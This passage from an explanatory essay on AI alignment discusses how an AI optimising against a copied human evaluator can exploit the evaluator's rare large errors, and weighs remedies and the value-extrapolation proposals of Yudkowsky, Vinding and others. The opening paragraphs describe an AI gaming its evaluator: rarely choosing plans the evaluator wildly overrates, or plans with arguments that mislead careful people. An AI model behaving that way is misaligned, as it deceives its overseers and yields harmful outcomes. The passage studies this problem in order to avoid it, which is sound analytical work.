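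Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, as in Donoso's formula. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, this doesn't prevent the problem when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can keep nearly all its behaviour the same but rarely do something the evaluator enormously overrates, which raises its average score a lot for a small penalty.

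The AI could also take the evaluator's errors into account. In the example, suppose it knows that 1% of plans produce wild errors. A score of 4.3 probably doesn't come from a wild error, and the AI would estimate the plan's true value at about 1.9. A score of 15 almost certainly does, and the AI would estimate that plan's true value at about 0.15. An AI that maximised its estimate of the true value would prefer the plan that scored 4.3.

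This works very well when the AI knows how often Ines makes mistakes and how large they are. In practice, the AI would have to estimate both, mostly from mistakes someone had already noticed. Turner objects that a wide enough search will then find plans for which the estimate of the error is wrong. The remedy may still be worthwhile, because a bad plan would get through only if Ines's evaluator and the estimate of its reliability were both wrong about it, and that may be true of few plans.

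Letting the evaluator reflect could reduce the errors themselves. It could ask what a description left out, wait before deciding, or question why a plan seemed so good. This would require including much of Ines's reasoning in the extract. Suppose reflection made wild errors a thousand times rarer. An AI that compared 1,000 plans would then hardly ever meet one, but an AI that compared a million would meet about ten, as before. Some plans might also contain arguments that mislead people because they think carefully about them. Turner expects that a long enough search would find sequences of events that impair even a large group of people who had thousands of years to think.

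An AI that reflected on its own methods might foresee this problem. If it wanted good outcomes and knew that searching exhaustively for high scores tended to produce bad outcomes, it would have a reason to search differently. But it would already have to want good outcomes, which leaves Shah's question of how to make an AI want them.

### One brain on one day

So far, a mistake has meant a judgement that differs from what Ines would think on reflection. A copy made on Thursday contains only what she thinks on Thursday and whatever abilities would lead her to change her mind.

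A snapshot doesn't drift, other people can test it repeatedly, and nobody can alter it by influencing Ines after the scan. But she can't alter it either. If she later has children, moves to another country or hears a good argument about the medicine that stops ageing, and changes her mind, the AI will keep enforcing the opinions she held when she was scanned.

A copied evaluator is also a snapshot of only one person. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right standard for AI, and point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists. Choosing the donor carefully would avoid the worst cases, but the people choosing would need some other standard for good values. If they could state that standard precisely, they might not need a donor.

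Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is meant to avoid both problems. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision, while giving him box B does what he would have asked for if he had known more. Yudkowsky extends this to everything people might want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would work this out for everyone, not just one donor, and act where the resulting wishes agree. Where they conflict, or where the AI can't tell what someone would have wanted, it should hold back. June Ku's program for idealising and combining people's values is a later attempt to make a similar idea precise.

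Magnus Vinding, in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that nobody could do this with any precision. His first reason is that people disagree about fundamental questions. Some philosophers think the ideal number of future sentient beings is zero, and others think it is very large. A compromise would conflict badly with somebody's values, however clearly everyone expressed their values.

This is a serious objection to combining everyone's *present* values. Yudkowsky hopes that some of the disagreement would disappear if people knew more and discussed it longer, and his AI is meant to hold back where people still disagree. But holding back isn't neutral when the question is how many people should exist, because some number will exist anyway, and Vinding's two groups of philosophers won't both be happy with that number.

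Vinding's second reason applies even to Ines alone. A brain holds far less information than it would take to describe the world precisely, so he thinks no brain could contain preferences about every moral dilemma that will ever arise. He says our preferences are about as informative on alien states of consciousness as those of our ancestors ten million years ago would be on colonising space.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues reach a related conclusion mathematically. They calculate how much information about someone's preferences an AI needs before it can safely maximise a measure of outcomes. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the AI needs in reserve in case most prove impossible. For the AI that manages software, they suggest this could be millions or billions of terabytes,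 which is far more than any brain is likely to store.

However, both arguments are weaker than they look, because a short rule can cover an unlimited number of cases. A pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has added before, without storing the answers. If Ines objects to people freezing in a power cut, she objects to every way it could happen. The main theorem by Marklund and colleagues assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help to predict the value of another. They also argue that a limited kind of generalisation wouldn't help much, but they leave fuller treatments to later work. If Ines's true values are whatever her brain would conclude on reflection, they can't require more information than her brain contains, plus what she learns along the way.

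Vinding's stronger argument concerns what a person learns while her values are being extrapolated. He says he changed from classical utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, after reading a modest number of arguments he hadn't considered. If a few arguments can reverse someone's answer to a fundamental question, the result of extrapolating her values may depend on which arguments she hears first. He compares idealising a person's preferences to idealising our ancestors' DNA, which evolved into ours although nothing in it made humans the correct result.

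Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He called it "spread" when a person's extrapolated wishes scatter in different directions, and wanted the AI to treat a large spread as a reason not to act. If someone could simulate a hundred ways Ines might spend the next ten years thinking, and 97 of them led her to favour the medicine, the AI would have a fairly clear answer despite her doubts today. If 55 led her to favour it and 45 to oppose it, her brain wouldn't settle the matter, and the AI would have to leave the choice to her or to somebody else. Nobody knows how many important questions would be like the second case. Vinding expects most would, and thinks the best anyone can do is give machines rough rules that people with different values can accept.
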